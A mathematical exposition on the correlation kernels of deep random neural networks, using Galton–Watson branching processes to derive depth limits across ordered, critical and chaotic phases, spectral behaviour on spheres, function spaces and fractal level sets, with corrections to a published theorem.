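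The effect of smoothing ReLU's kink at a given depth also depends on how wide the rounding is. At depth 200, two representations in a ReLU network are about 0.05 radians apart, so a neuron's inputs X and Y typically differ by about 0.05. Rounding the kink over a much narrower range would make G″(1) finite and eventually change the rate to 1/L, but it would hardly affect the first 200 layers. A useful experiment would round the kink by different amounts, keep each network at the edge, and test whether accuracy improves once the rounding is wide enough to affect K_L at the network's depth.

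### The effect of a jump

A jump in the activation itself has a stronger effect than a kink. For the step function,

1 − G(1 − ε) = arccos(1 − ε)/π ≈ √(2ε)/π.

The reason is again that X and Y fall on opposite sides of zero with probability θ/π, but now the outputs of those neurons differ by a fixed amount, however close the two inputs are. The slope at one is infinite, so no factor μ describes how nearby inputs separate. As long as ε is small, the approximation can be iterated exactly:

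ε_L ≈ (2/π²)(π²ε_0/2)^(1/2^L).

Each layer halves the logarithm of π²ε/2, so nearby inputs separate at a doubly exponential rate. If ε starts at 10⁻¹², its values after the first five layers are 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, 0.0078, 0.040 and 0.090, and its limit is 0.210. Once the correlation is near ξ ≈ 0.790, convergence is exponential, as in any other chaotic network with ξ > 0, and each layer multiplies the remaining distance to ξ by G′(ξ) ≈ 0.52.

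In a chaotic network with finite slope, separating the same pair of inputs takes about ln(1/ε)/ln μ layers, or roughly 170 for tanh and 400 for GELU, so inputs that start about μ^{−L} apart are still separating at layer L. Liang and Tran-Bach therefore move the inputs closer together as depth grows to obtain a non-trivial limit.

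## Rescaling the inputs to obtain a non-trivial limit: the branching-process view

How close the inputs have to be for the limit to be non-trivial depends on the shape of K_L near ρ = 1 at large depth. Liang and Tran-Bach treat the squared Hermite coefficients as probabilities, which turns this into a question about the growth of a random population. Probabilists had largely answered that question by the end of the 1960s.

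### The composed kernel as a generating function

A Galton–Watson process describes a population that starts with one individual. Every individual has a random number N of children, independently of the others and with the same distribution. Write Z_L for the size of generation L, so that Z_0 = 1 and Z_{L+1} is the sum of Z_L independent copies of N. Given a normalised activation φ, let

P(N = k) = a_k².

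The layer map is then the generating function of N, because G(ρ) = Σ a_k² ρ^k = E[ρ^N]. The composed kernel is the generating function of generation L:

K_L(ρ) = E[ρ^{Z_L}] for −1 ≤ ρ ≤ 1.

The proof is by induction. At L = 0 both sides equal ρ. Suppose the identity holds at depth L. Given Z_L, the next generation is a sum of Z_L independent copies of N, so the conditional expectation of ρ^{Z_{L+1}} is G(ρ)^{Z_L}. Therefore

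E[ρ^{Z_{L+1}}] = E[G(ρ)^{Z_L}] = K_L(G(ρ)) = K_{L+1}(ρ).

The family tree runs from the network's output back to its input. The degree-k part of the last activation contributes the k-th power of the correlation one layer down, which corresponds to k children. Each of those k factors is itself a value of the layer map and expands in the same way. The bottom of the tree has Z_L factors, each equal to the input correlation ρ.

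Most quantities from the earlier sections have a counterpart in the population.

| Network | Population |
|---|---|
| Weight a_k² on degree k | Probability of having k children |
| Slope at one, μ | Mean number of children |
| Fixed point ξ | Probability that the population dies out |
| Ordered, critical, chaotic | Subcritical, critical, supercritical |
| Centred activation | Everyone has at least one child |
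| Activation with a kink | Number of children has infinite variance |
| Activation with a jump | Number of children has infinite mean |

The third row holds because K_L(0) = P(Z_L = 0), which rises to the extinction probability as L grows. The textbook theorem on extinction, which *Harry Kesten (1931-2019), a personal and scientific tribute* (2020) recalls, therefore gives the earlier result that ξ = 1 exactly when μ ≤ 1, except for linear activations without a mean. Random biases raise the probability of having no children, and a residual connection raises the probability of having exactly one.

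For the ReLU, an individual has no children with probability 0.318, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.159. It has four or more with the remaining probability of 0.023, and these large families raise the mean to exactly 1.

The coefficient of ρ^k in K_L is P(Z_L = k). The distribution of Z_L therefore gives the squared Hermite coefficients of the single-layer activation that reproduces an L-layer network.

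### The zoomed limit in the chaotic phase

Let μ be finite and above 1. Each individual has μ children on average, so E[Z_{L+1} | Z_L] = μZ_L, and the ratio Z_L/μ^L is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Because this martingale is non-negative, it converges with probability 1 to a limit W.

Now let the correlation between the two inputs be e^{−t/μ^L} for a fixed t ≥ 0, which for large L is about 1 − t/μ^L. The angle between them is then about √(2t/μ^L). The identity gives

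K_L(e^{−t/μ^L}) = E[e^{−tZ_L/μ^L}] → Λ(t), where Λ(t) = E[e^{−tW}].

The quantity inside the expectation always lies between 0 and 1, which justifies taking the limit inside. The zoomed limit Λ is thus the Laplace transform of W. It satisfies a functional equation, since

K_{L+1}(e^{−μt/μ^{L+1}}) = G(K_L(e^{−t/μ^L})), and hence Λ(μt) = G(Λ(t)).

In a deep network, adding a layer has the same effect as multiplying t by μ. If K_L is plotted against the logarithm of 1 − ρ, each added layer shifts the curve by ln μ without changing its shape.

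Letting t go to infinity in the functional equation shows that Λ(∞) = P(W = 0) is a fixed point of G, so it is either ξ or 1. If it is ξ, the zoomed limit Λ(t) falls from 1 to ξ as t increases. If it is 1, then W = 0 with probability 1 and Λ(t) = 1 for every t, so this choice of scale gives a trivial limit.

Kesten and Stigum's theorem of 1966 decides between the two cases. In the form given by Lyons, Pemantle and Peres, in *Conceptual Proofs of L log L Criteria*, three conditions are equivalent for finite μ above 1: P(W = 0) = ξ; E[W] = 1; and

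Σ a_k² k log k < ∞.

The sum starts at k = 2. It converges for every smooth activation in common use and for activations with kinks, whose weights a_k² shrink like k^{−5/2}.

Liang and Tran-Bach's Theorem 3.4 applies this result to networks. It has three parts:

- If μ ≤ 1 and φ is not linear, K_L(e^{−t}) tends to 1.
- If μ > 1 and Σ a_k² k log k is finite, K_L(e^{−t/μ^L}) tends to ξ + (1 − ξ)E[e^{−tW_φ}], where W_φ is a positive random variable that depends on the activation.
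- If μ > 1 and the sum is infinite, K_L(e^{−t/m^L}) tends to 0 for every t > 0 and every m > 0.

The second part agrees with the limit Λ if W_φ is W conditioned on survival. Its mean is then 1/(1 − ξ), because the martingale has mean 1 when extinct populations are included. Liang and Tran-Bach's appendix instead gives W_φ a mean of 1. The variance in their appendix, Var(N)/(μ² − μ), is also that of the unconditioned W, as the lecture notes *Branching Processes I* confirm. Using a mean of 1 would stretch the predicted curve along the t-axis by a factor of 1/(1 − ξ), about 4.2 for GELU. For centred activations, ξ = 0 and the two versions agree.

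The theorem's further claim that W_φ has a continuous density requires φ to have weight on at least two degrees, because if φ is a single Hermite polynomial, W is a constant and has no density. Under the two-degree condition, Harris proved that W has a density on the positive numbers when N has finite variance, and Athreya later extended the result to every supercritical process, as *On properties of a class of strong limits for supercritical superprocesses* (2018) recounts.

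### Limits in closed form

For φ = h_2, everyone has exactly two children. Then Z_L = 2^L and W = 1, so

Λ(t) = e^{−t}.

The functional equation becomes e^{−2t} = (e^{−t})². This is also the smallest limit possible. The function e^{−x} is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

K_L(e^{−s}) = E[e^{−sZ_L}] ≥ e^{−sμ^L}

at every depth, and with s = t/μ^L the right-hand side is e^{−t}.

A geometric number of children also leads to explicit formulas. Let a_k² = (1 − p)p^k for k ≥ 0, which has mean μ = p/(1 − p). The layer map is

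G(ρ) = 1/(1 + μ(1 − ρ)).

With ε = 1 − ρ, a layer takes 1/ε to 1 + 1/(με). This is a linear rule for 1/ε, so L layers give

1/(1 − K_L) = 1/(μ^L ε) + 1 + 1/μ + … + 1/μ^{L−1}.

Setting ε = t/μ^L turns the first term into 1/t, and for μ > 1 the rest converges to μ/(μ − 1). The fixed point is ξ = 1/μ, and therefore

Λ(t) = ξ + (1 − ξ)²/(1 − ξ + t).

This is the Laplace transform of a variable that is 0 with probability ξ and otherwise exponential with mean 1/(1 − ξ). Abraham and Delmas (2017), in *Asymptotic properties of expansive Galton-Watson trees*, give the same distribution for a slightly larger family of geometric laws. They note that the density of W is known explicitly in only one other case.

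The formula can also be used to check the normalisation. At μ = 2 and t = 1 it gives Λ = 2/3, whereas normalising the mean to 1 given survival would give 3/4.

If each individual has k children with probability 2^{−k} for k ≥ 1, the layer map is ρ/(2 − ρ) and Λ(t) = 1/(1 + t). The table compares this centred version with three other activations that have μ = 2. The row for the exponential comes from iterating the functional equation numerically.

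| Layer map, all with μ = 2 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 8 | Limit ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ², from h_2 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| ρ/(2 − ρ), centred geometric | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0 |
| e^{2(ρ − 1)}, exponential activation | 0.672 | 0.519 | 0.382 | 0.290 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| 1/(3 − 2ρ), geometric | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.500 |

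All four networks separate nearby inputs at the same initial rate, but the separation slows down at different points. For small t, if G″(1) is finite,

Λ(t) = 1 − t + G″(1)t²/(2μ(μ − 1)) + ….

Convergence to Λ is fast. Two inputs with correlation e^{−1/1024} are about 2.5° apart, and after ten layers with the exponential activation their correlation is within about 0.0001 of Λ(1).

The zoomed limit Λ retains much more information about the activation than ξ does. Since G(s) = Λ(μΛ^{−1}(s)) for s between ξ and 1, Λ and the slope μ together determine the whole layer map. The slope is needed because every h_k with k ≥ 2 has the same limit, e^{−t}.

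At the other end, where t is large, Λ(t) is close to ξ and the functional equation gives

Λ(μt) − ξ ≈ G′(ξ)(Λ(t) − ξ).

So Λ(t) − ξ decays like t^{−ν}, where μ^{−ν} = G′(ξ). For the exponential activation in the table, ν is about 1.30. The same exponent appears when the inputs stay fixed. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci, 2026) shows that, for activations with G′(ξ) > 0 and a regular expansion of G near 1, (K_L(ρ) − ξ)/G′(ξ)^L converges to a function of ρ that diverges like (1 − ρ)^{−ν} as ρ approaches 1. Substituting 1 − ρ = t/μ^L and multiplying back by G′(ξ)^L gives t^{−ν} again, so the limit for fixed inputs is consistent with the decay found for inputs that move together.

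### What happens when Σ a_k² k log k is infinite

The third part of Theorem 3.4 is false whenever μ is finite. Jensen's inequality gives K_L(e^{−t/m^L}) ≥ exp(−t(μ/m)^L). For m > μ, this lower bound tends to 1, so the limit is 1. For m = μ, the bound is e^{−t}, which rules out a limit of 0, and Kesten and Stigum's theorem gives W = 0, so the limit is also 1.

Lyons and colleagues quote the result that if a supercritical population with finite mean survives, (1/L) log Z_L tends to log μ. For m < μ, Z_L/m^L therefore goes to infinity on survival. It equals 0 after extinction, so the kernel tends to ξ. The theorem gives a limit of 0, which is correct at these scales only if ξ = 0. Its proof omits the populations that die out, each of which contributes 1 to the expectation.

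The table gives the corrected limits of K_L(e^{−t/m^L}) for t > 0.

| Activation | m < μ | m = μ | m > μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 < μ < ∞, Σ a_k² k log k finite | ξ | Λ(t) | 1 |
| 1 < μ < ∞, Σ a_k² k log k infinite | ξ | 1 | 1 |
| μ infinite | ξ | – | – |

The error comes from the appendix, which cites Kesten and Stigum as showing that Z_L/m^L tends to infinity for every m when the sum diverges. This cannot be true of a population whose mean size is μ^L. The version Liang and Tran-Bach published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2021 contains the same third part.

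The confusion may come from a similar statement that is true of a different process, which Lyons and colleagues use in their proof. They give each family tree an extra weight of Z_L/μ^L. The reweighted tree contains one line of descent that never ends, and each member of this line has k children with probability k a_k²/μ. Everyone else reproduces as before. The siblings of the line's members behave like immigrants who join the population in every generation.

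A batch of B immigrants in generation l has about Bμ^{L−l} descendants in generation L, so it adds about B/μ^l to the ratio Z_L/μ^L. If log B has a finite mean, the batches grow more slowly than any exponential, so these contributions have a finite sum. If log B has an infinite mean, infinitely many batches exceed c^l for every constant c, so the ratio is unbounded. The condition contains a logarithm because the mean of log B is finite exactly when Σ a_k² k log k is finite.

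In the second case, the reweighted population grows faster than any geometric rate. The mean μ^L of the original population therefore comes from increasingly rare and large populations. A typical surviving population is much smaller than μ^L, and W = 0.

### The Seneta–Heyde scaling

According to *Supercritical Superprocesses* (2017), Seneta proved in 1968 that for any supercritical population Z_L with a finite mean, there are constants c_L such that Z_L/c_L converges in distribution to a non-degenerate limit. Heyde strengthened this to convergence with probability 1. Abraham and Delmas choose the constants so that e^{−Z_L/c_L} is a martingale.

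For a network, this choice amounts to working backwards from the output. Pick a target correlation ρ* strictly between ξ and 1. The layer map is increasing on [ξ, 1] and maps this interval onto itself, so exactly one input correlation in it reaches ρ* after L layers. Write that input correlation as e^{−1/c_L}. Then

K_L(e^{−t/c_L}) = E[e^{−tZ_L/c_L}]

converges for every t, and at t = 1 it equals ρ* at every depth. The limit cannot be constant, since it is 1 at t = 0. It satisfies the same functional equation as before, and up to a rescaling of t it is the only Laplace transform of a non-degenerate variable that does.

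The ratio c_{L+1}/c_L increases to μ, so c_L still grows almost geometrically. If Σ a_k² k log k is finite, c_L is asymptotically a constant times μ^L. Otherwise c_L/μ^L tends to 0, so inputs at distance t/μ^L are too close together for L layers to separate them.

To construct an activation of the second kind, one needs weights for which Σ k a_k² converges but Σ a_k² k log k does not. The choice

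a_k² = C/(k² ln² k) for k ≥ 2, with a_0 = a_1 = 0,

works, because Σ 1/(k ln² k) converges and Σ 1/(k ln k) diverges. Normalisation requires C ≈ 1.444, which gives μ ≈ 3.05. The activation is φ = Σ a_k h_k, with any choice of signs.

Near ρ = 1, the layer map of this activation multiplies 1 − ρ by approximately

μ − C/ln(1/(1 − ρ)).

The second term is the contribution missing from degrees above about 1/(1 − ρ). For inputs about μ^{−l} apart it is C/(l ln μ), and multiplying the factors over L layers gives

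c_L ≈ constant × μ^L L^{−0.43}, where the exponent 0.43 is C/(μ ln μ).

The two scales therefore differ only by a power of the depth. At 100 layers, L^{−0.43} is still 0.14, so K_L(e^{−t/μ^L}) approaches its limit of 1 slowly.

Such activations are unusual. An activation with a kink is too smooth for the sum to diverge, and one with a jump has infinite μ. The borderline case is a cusp such as √|x|/ln(1/|x|) near zero, whose squared derivative is only just integrable. Among activations used in practice, the third part of the theorem therefore applies only to those with jumps.

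### Activations with a jump

If μ is infinite, then for any chosen factor, a layer multiplies sufficiently small distances 1 − ρ by more than that factor. With the factor m², inputs that start m^{−L} apart reach a fixed distance after about L/2 layers, and the other L/2 layers take their correlation to ξ. The kernel therefore tends to ξ at every geometric scale. Theorem 3.4 gives this limit as 0, which is correct for the sign function, which is centred, but the limit for the step function is 0.790.

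Abraham and Delmas point out that no Seneta–Heyde constants exist when the mean is infinite. The step function shows why. While the inputs are close together, each layer approximately takes the square root of y = π²(1 − ρ)/2. To keep the output away from both 1 and ξ, one has to choose

1 − ρ = (2/π²) u^{2^L} with 0 < u < 1.

The correlation after L layers then converges to a function H(u), which satisfies H(√u) = G(H(u)) and decreases from 1 at u = 0 to ξ as u approaches 1. For example, H(1/2) ≈ 0.898. With five layers, the inputs corresponding to u = 1/2 already have 1 − ρ ≈ 4.7 × 10^{−11}.

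Multiplying 1 − ρ by a constant t changes u only by the factor t^{1/2^L}, which tends to 1. For any sequence c_L, the values of K_L(e^{−t/c_L}) at different positive t therefore approach each other as L grows, so no linear rescaling gives a limit that varies over t > 0. In the branching process, H describes the logarithm of the population size. The expectation E[e^{−sZ_L}] is approximately the probability that Z_L is below 1/s, so H(u) is the limit of the probability that 2^{−L} ln Z_L is below ln(1/u), counting extinct populations as below this threshold.

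### The ordered phase

When μ ≤ 1, K_L tends to 1 no matter how the inputs approach each other. One gets the non-trivial limits by also magnifying the distance between the outputs, 1 − K_L.

In the ordered phase it is enough to magnify the output and leave the inputs alone. Splitting the expectation according to whether the population has survived gives

1 − K_L(ρ) = P(Z_L > 0)(1 − E[ρ^{Z_L} | Z_L > 0]).

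A theorem that goes back to Yaglom says that the size of a subcritical population, given that it has survived to generation L, converges in distribution as L grows. Let B(ρ) be the generating function of the limit. Since P(Z_L > 0) = 1 − K_L(0),

(1 − K_L(ρ))/(1 − K_L(0)) → 1 − B(ρ).

B satisfies 1 − B(G(ρ)) = μ(1 − B(ρ)), so one more layer multiplies the whole profile by μ. For the geometric law with μ < 1, the explicit iterates give

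(1 − K_L(ρ))/μ^L → (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/(1 − μρ).

The survival probability P(Z_L > 0) is of exact order μ^L only if Σ a_k² k log k is finite. Heathcote, Seneta and Vere-Jones proved this subcritical counterpart of Kesten and Stigum's theorem in 1967. If the sum is infinite, P(Z_L > 0)/μ^L tends to 0, but the distribution of Z_L conditional on survival still converges. Di Lillo and colleagues prove directly that (1 − K_L(ρ))/μ^L converges uniformly over all correlations, under a regularity condition on G near 1.

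The limiting profile shows how much an ordered network distorts the original geometry. With the exponential activation at a² = 0.5, the ratio of the squared distance between inputs with correlation 0.5 to that between orthogonal inputs starts at 0.5 and settles at about 0.61 as depth grows.

### Critical networks

At μ = 1 one has to magnify both the input and the output distance. Suppose first that G″(1) is finite. As the section on rates showed, each layer then increases 1/(1 − ρ) by about b = G″(1)/2 once the inputs are close. Start at 1 − ρ ≈ t/L, so that the reciprocal begins at L/t. After L layers it is about L/t + bL, and therefore

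L(1 − K_L(e^{−t/L})) → t/(1 + tG″(1)/2).

The approximation holds throughout because the distance never exceeds its initial value, which tends to 0. For the geometric law with μ = 1, where G″(1) = 2, the rule for the reciprocal is exact.

Two classical theorems about critical populations give the same formula. The variance of the number of children is σ² = G″(1) when μ = 1. Kolmogorov's estimate says that L P(Z_L > 0) tends to 2/σ². Yaglom's limit law says that Z_L/L, given survival, approaches an exponential variable with mean σ²/2, whose Laplace transform is 1/(1 + tσ²/2). Combining them gives

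L(1 − E[e^{−tZ_L/L}]) → (2/σ²)(1 − 1/(1 + tσ²/2)) = t/(1 + tσ²/2).

Kolmogorov and Yaglom assumed a finite third moment, and Kesten, Ney and Spitzer later reduced this to a finite variance.

For small t the limit is close to t, so the network barely changes the distance between inputs much closer than 2/(G″(1)L). For large t the limit approaches 2/G″(1), the common rescaled distance to which all well-separated pairs shrink. For intermediate t, where 1 − ρ is of order 1/L, the network reduces the distance, but the result still depends on the initial distance.

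The ReLU is critical too, but its number of children has infinite variance. Here (1 − ρ)^{−1/2} is the quantity that grows at a constant rate, by √2/(3π) ≈ 0.150 per layer, so the inputs have to be closer together. With 1 − ρ = t/L² it starts at L/√t, and

L²(1 − K_L(1 − t/L²)) → (t^{−1/2} + √2/(3π))^{−2}.

As t goes to infinity the right-hand side tends to 9π²/2 ≈ 44.4, the constant for fixed inputs. The formula is simpler in terms of the angle θ between the representations. Since 1 − ρ ≈ θ²/2,

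1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ_0 + L/(3π).

Each ReLU layer adds about 0.106 to the reciprocal of the angle between two inputs, when that angle is small and measured in radians. An initial angle of 3π/L, which is 5.4° for 100 layers, therefore halves over L layers. For inputs that start at this angle, the next term in the expansion changes the predicted value of 1 − K_100 by only about 1 per cent, so the formula for rescaled inputs is much more accurate at this depth than the formula for fixed inputs.

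A tanh network at the edge of chaos with σ_b² = 0.05 keeps inputs further apart than a ReLU network does. With G replaced by the correlation map C, the smooth formula gives an angle of about 14° after 100 layers for two inputs that start 20° apart. In a ReLU network of the same depth, they end up about 4° apart.

The populations differ in the same way. In the smooth case, the population survives to generation L with probability of order 1/L, and a surviving population has about L members. For the ReLU, the survival probability is about 44.4/L². Since the mean population size is always 1, a surviving population has about L²/44.4 members on average. This agrees with the infinite-variance case of the Kesten–Ney–Spitzer theorem, in which L P(Z_L > 0) tends to 0 and Z_L/L, given survival, tends to infinity.

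Both critical limits are cases of one formula. Suppose that near ρ = 1 a layer takes ε = 1 − ρ to ε − c_1 ε^{1+p} + … for some p > 0. Then each layer increases ε^{−p} by about pc_1, and

L^{1/p}(1 − K_L(1 − tL^{−1/p})) → (t^{−p} + pc_1)^{−1/p}.

Smooth activations have p = 1 and the ReLU has p = 1/2. As t grows, the right-hand side tends to (pc_1)^{−1/p}, the constant that Di Lillo and colleagues obtain for fixed inputs. They also show that, for fixed inputs, the leading term of order L^{−1/p} is followed by a correction of order L^{−1/p − 1} log L that is the same for every pair of distinct inputs. The starting correlation first affects the expansion at order L^{−1/p − 1}, which is 1/L² for smooth activations and 1/L³ for the ReLU.

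## What depth does to the frequencies and geometry of random network functions

The limits so far compare two inputs at a time, but K_L also determines how fast a random network oscillates as a function of its input, how long its level sets are and how many peaks it has. With L infinitely wide hidden layers and a linear output neuron of unit variance, the network is a Gaussian process T_L with covariance E[T_L(x)T_L(y)] = K_L(⟨x, y⟩). Its inputs lie on S^d, the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, so S^1 is the circle and S^2 is the ordinary sphere.

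### The share of variance at each frequency

One can write a function on the circle as a sum of waves cos kθ and sin kθ with frequencies k = 0, 1, 2, …. Spherical harmonics play the same role on the sphere S^d. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial whose terms all have degree k and whose Laplacian is zero, evaluated on the sphere. Harmonics of degree 0 are constants, those of degree 1 are linear functions, and those of higher degree oscillate faster. On S^2 there are 2k + 1 independent harmonics of degree k, and on S^d their number grows like k^{d−1}.

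Rotating the sphere leaves the distribution of T_L unchanged. Its coefficients in this basis are therefore independent Gaussians, and their variance depends only on the degree. These variances form the angular power spectrum. Adding them up over all harmonics of one degree gives that degree's share of the variance of T_L, and the shares sum to 1. In their 2024 paper, Di Lillo and colleagues treat the shares as the distribution of a random frequency X_L, which they call the spectral law. In terms of the kernel,

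K_L(ρ) = Σ_k P(X_L = k) p_k(ρ),

where p_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k for S^d, scaled so that p_k(1) = 1. On the circle, p_k(cos θ) = cos kθ.

Dividing P(X_L = k) by the number of harmonics of degree k gives the eigenvalue λ_k of the kernel. Liang and Tran-Bach use the branching process to compute λ_k as a weighted sum of the probabilities that generation L has k, k + 2, k + 4, … members. Only these population sizes contribute, because ρ^n is a combination of p_n, p_{n−2}, p_{n−4} and so on. The weights depend on the dimension but not on the activation or the depth.

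On the circle, the formula reduces to a random walk. Since cos θ is the average of e^{iθ} and e^{−iθ}, (cos θ)^n is the average of e^{iθS}, where S is the endpoint of a walk with n independent steps of ±1. The kernel is E[(cos θ)^{Z_L}], so X_L has the distribution of |S| for a walk with Z_L steps.

With one ReLU layer, for example, the population has 0, 1 or 2 members with probabilities 0.318, 0.5 and 0.159. A two-step walk ends where it started half the time, so frequency 0 has probability 0.318 + 0.080 from families of size 0 and 2, and larger families raise this to 4/π² ≈ 0.405. Frequency 1 has probability 0.5 and frequency 2 has probability 0.090. Odd frequencies from 3 upwards have probability 0 because the ReLU has no odd family sizes above 1.

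### How the frequencies move with depth

The slope of p_k at 1 is k(k + d − 1)/d, and the slope of K_L there is μ^L. Differentiating the expansion of K_L gives

E[X_L(X_L + d − 1)] = dμ^L.

The left-hand side is also the mean squared length of the gradient of T_L. Therefore, at every point of the sphere, the slope of T_L in any one direction has variance μ^L.

Di Lillo and colleagues extend this to higher moments. For a kernel with derivatives of all orders at ρ = 1, they prove:

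- If μ < 1, every moment of X_L is at most of order μ^L.
- If μ = 1, the mean tends to 0, the second moment stays between 1 and d, and E[X_L^{2n}] grows like L^{n−1} for n ≥ 2.
- If μ > 1, E[X_L^{2n}] grows like μ^{nL}.

The random walk explains these rates. A smooth critical population survives with probability of order 1/L. If it survives, it has about L members, so the walk ends about √L from its start. The moment of order 2n is therefore of order (1/L) × L^n. The mean in the identity above tends to zero, so the second moment tends to d.

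In the chaotic phase, a share ξ of the variance ends up at degree 0, and the remaining 1 − ξ moves to frequencies of order μ^{L/2}. The zoomed limit from the branching process gives the distribution of these frequencies. On the circle, a walk of about μ^L W steps ends at about μ^{L/2}√W times a standard Gaussian. On S^d, X_L/μ^{L/2} converges to √W times the length of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions.

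Di Lillo and colleagues estimated the spectra on S^2 from 200 random networks with 500 neurons per layer. The table gives the degree up to which the spectrum must be summed to reach a given share of the variance.

| Depth | ReLU, 99% | ReLU, 99.99% | tanh, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 36 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 48 | 15 |
| 60 | 2 | 52 | 77 |
| 80 | 1 | 59 | 399 |

From depth 20 on, the tanh column grows by a factor of 5.0 to 5.2 every 20 layers, closely matching μ^{10} ≈ 5.15. The ReLU network has almost all its variance at the lowest degrees, with the last hundredth of a per cent spread over higher ones. At infinite width, degree 0 alone would hold over 99 per cent by depth 60, so the simulated values of 2 and 1 are slightly high, perhaps because the simulated width is finite.

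The ReLU does not satisfy the smoothness condition for the higher moments. If the kernel has only r derivatives at ρ = 1, X_L has only 2r finite moments. The ReLU's kernel has one derivative there, so X_L has a finite mean and second moment, but its fourth moment is infinite at every depth.

### Nearly constant functions that do not flatten

At criticality, T_L approaches a random constant in mean square, yet its slope in each direction keeps variance 1. Di Lillo and colleagues express this through Sobolev norms, which measure the size of a function together with its derivatives. In the ordered phase T_L converges to a constant in every such norm that the kernel's smoothness allows. At criticality, it converges in mean square only. (For the ordered phase they state that the variance of the first derivative is o(μ^L), but by the identity above it is exactly dμ^L.)

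They attribute the remaining slope to isolated spikes, which cover a negligible part of the sphere and narrow with depth. Such spikes would indeed have little effect on the mean square and a large one on the derivatives. But a Gaussian function whose slope has the same distribution at every point cannot have its steep places confined to a small part of the sphere.

A fine ripple is a better description. For the ReLU, the survival probability of 44.4/L² found earlier implies that the part of T_L that varies over the sphere has a standard deviation of about 6.7/L. A surviving population is of order L², so the frequencies are of order L. The ripple's height shrinks as fast as its frequency grows, which keeps the slope constant. In a smooth critical network, the height is of order 1/√L and the frequency is of order √L.

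The simulated functions are consistent with this. The average gap between the maximum and minimum of a ReLU network on S^2 fell from 3.0 at depth 1 to 0.64 at depth 80. With the activation e^{−x²/2}, which is in the ordered phase, the gap was already about 0.00003 at depth 20. For tanh, the gap rose from 3.5 to 9.8. The variance at each point stays the same, but a function with more oscillations has more chances to reach an extreme value.

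### Deep and shallow ReLU kernels define the same function space

Bietti and Bach (2020) showed in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that deep and shallow ReLU kernels have essentially the same space of functions, which seems to conflict with these differences between depths. They argued that the kernel description therefore cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks.

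Their main theorem derives the decay of the eigenvalues from the behaviour of the kernel at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Suppose that near ρ = 1

K(1 − t) = polynomial in t + ct^γ + …,

where γ is not an integer, and that a similar expansion with the same γ holds near −1. Then λ_k decays like k^{−d−2γ} on S^d, unless the contributions from the two ends cancel for even or for odd k. The proof integrates by parts, much as one does to show that the Fourier coefficients of a smooth function decay quickly. If a kernel is infinitely differentiable at both ends, its eigenvalues decay faster than any power of k.

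The earlier expansion of the ReLU's layer map has γ = 3/2 and c ≈ 0.300. Substituting it into itself adds the coefficients of t^{3/2} and leaves the exponent alone, so

K_L(1 − t) = 1 − t + Lct^{3/2} + ….

At every depth, γ = 3/2 and λ_k decays like k^{−d−3}. The squared norm of a function in the kernel's space is the sum of its squared harmonic coefficients, each divided by the corresponding λ_k. Two kernels whose eigenvalues differ by at most a constant factor therefore define the same space, and their norms also differ by at most a constant factor. Networks with one hidden layer and no biases are a partial exception, because their kernel lacks the odd degrees from 3 upwards, which are present with two or more layers.

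This result concerns the tail of the spectrum, while the concentration at low degrees concerns its bulk. On the circle, for k much larger than L, the expansion gives

P(X_L = k) ≈ 4L/(π²k⁴).

Going from 1 to 100 layers multiplies the tail by about 100, averaged over even and odd k, but does not change its power law. It also raises the share of the variance at frequency 0 from 40.5 to about 99.7 per cent. At 100 layers, the shares beyond frequency 1,000 total about 10^{−8}. They determine which functions belong to the space but barely affect the values of a typical T_L.

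In general, as Di Lillo and colleagues point out, the tail of the spectrum determines the function space, while the whole spectrum describes the random function. The constants that Bietti and Bach's equivalence leaves out can also be large. On S^2 and in higher dimensions, the share of degree 1 in a ReLU network of depth L falls like 1/L³. The squared norm of a fixed linear function therefore grows like L³, whereas that of a harmonic of very high degree falls like 1/L.

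Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the result to activations that are smooth except at zero. Let s be the order of the first derivative of φ that jumps there, so s is 1 for ReLU, leaky ReLU and SELU, and 2 for the ELU used earlier. With random biases and s ≥ 1, the kernel's space at every depth is the Sobolev space of order d/2 + s + 1/2, which contains the functions whose derivatives up to that (possibly fractional) order are square-integrable.

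For other activations the space can change with depth. A polynomial activation of degree m gives the polynomials of degree up to m^L. For an activation with a jump, the Sobolev order is d/2 + 2^{−L}, so the space contains rougher functions with each added layer. Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open the case of infinitely smooth activations other than polynomials. The space does grow for the exponential activation, because the eigenvalues on the circle decay like 1/k! after one layer and only like (ln k)^{−k} after two, ignoring factors of the form C^k.

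T_L is rougher than the functions in the kernel's space. For the ReLU on S^1 and S^2, Holzmüller and Schölpple show that it has Sobolev smoothness 3/2, again at every depth. They conjecture that finite ReLU networks have only smoothness 1, half an order less than the infinite-width limit. This cannot be right in the Sobolev scale they use, because |x| already belongs to every space of order below 3/2. The limit does gain half an order if smoothness is measured pointwise, by how fast the slope can change between nearby points.

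### Level sets and their fractal dimension

A level set of T_L is the set of inputs at which T_L equals a given value u. On S^2 it is usually a collection of curves, like the contour lines on a map. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the geometry of these level sets depends on how the layer map behaves near ρ = 1.

If 1 − G(1 − t) is of order t^β with β below 1, the level sets are fractal. Composing the layer map multiplies exponents, so 1 − K_L(1 − t) is of order t^{β^L}. For two inputs at a small angle θ, t is about θ²/2, so the values of T_L typically differ by order θ^{β^L}. The smaller this exponent, the more abruptly the function varies and the more often it crosses a given level. By the theorem, the level set has Hausdorff dimension d − β^L with positive probability, but not necessarily probability 1, because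 the function may miss the level. The graph of T_L has dimension d + 1 − β^L with probability 1.

For the step function, β = 1/2. On S^2 the network's level sets have dimension 1.5 after one layer, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, approaching the sphere's own dimension of 2. These fractional dimensions occur only at infinite width, because the output of a finite step network can change only where a first-layer neuron switches, which on S^2 happens along finitely many great circles.

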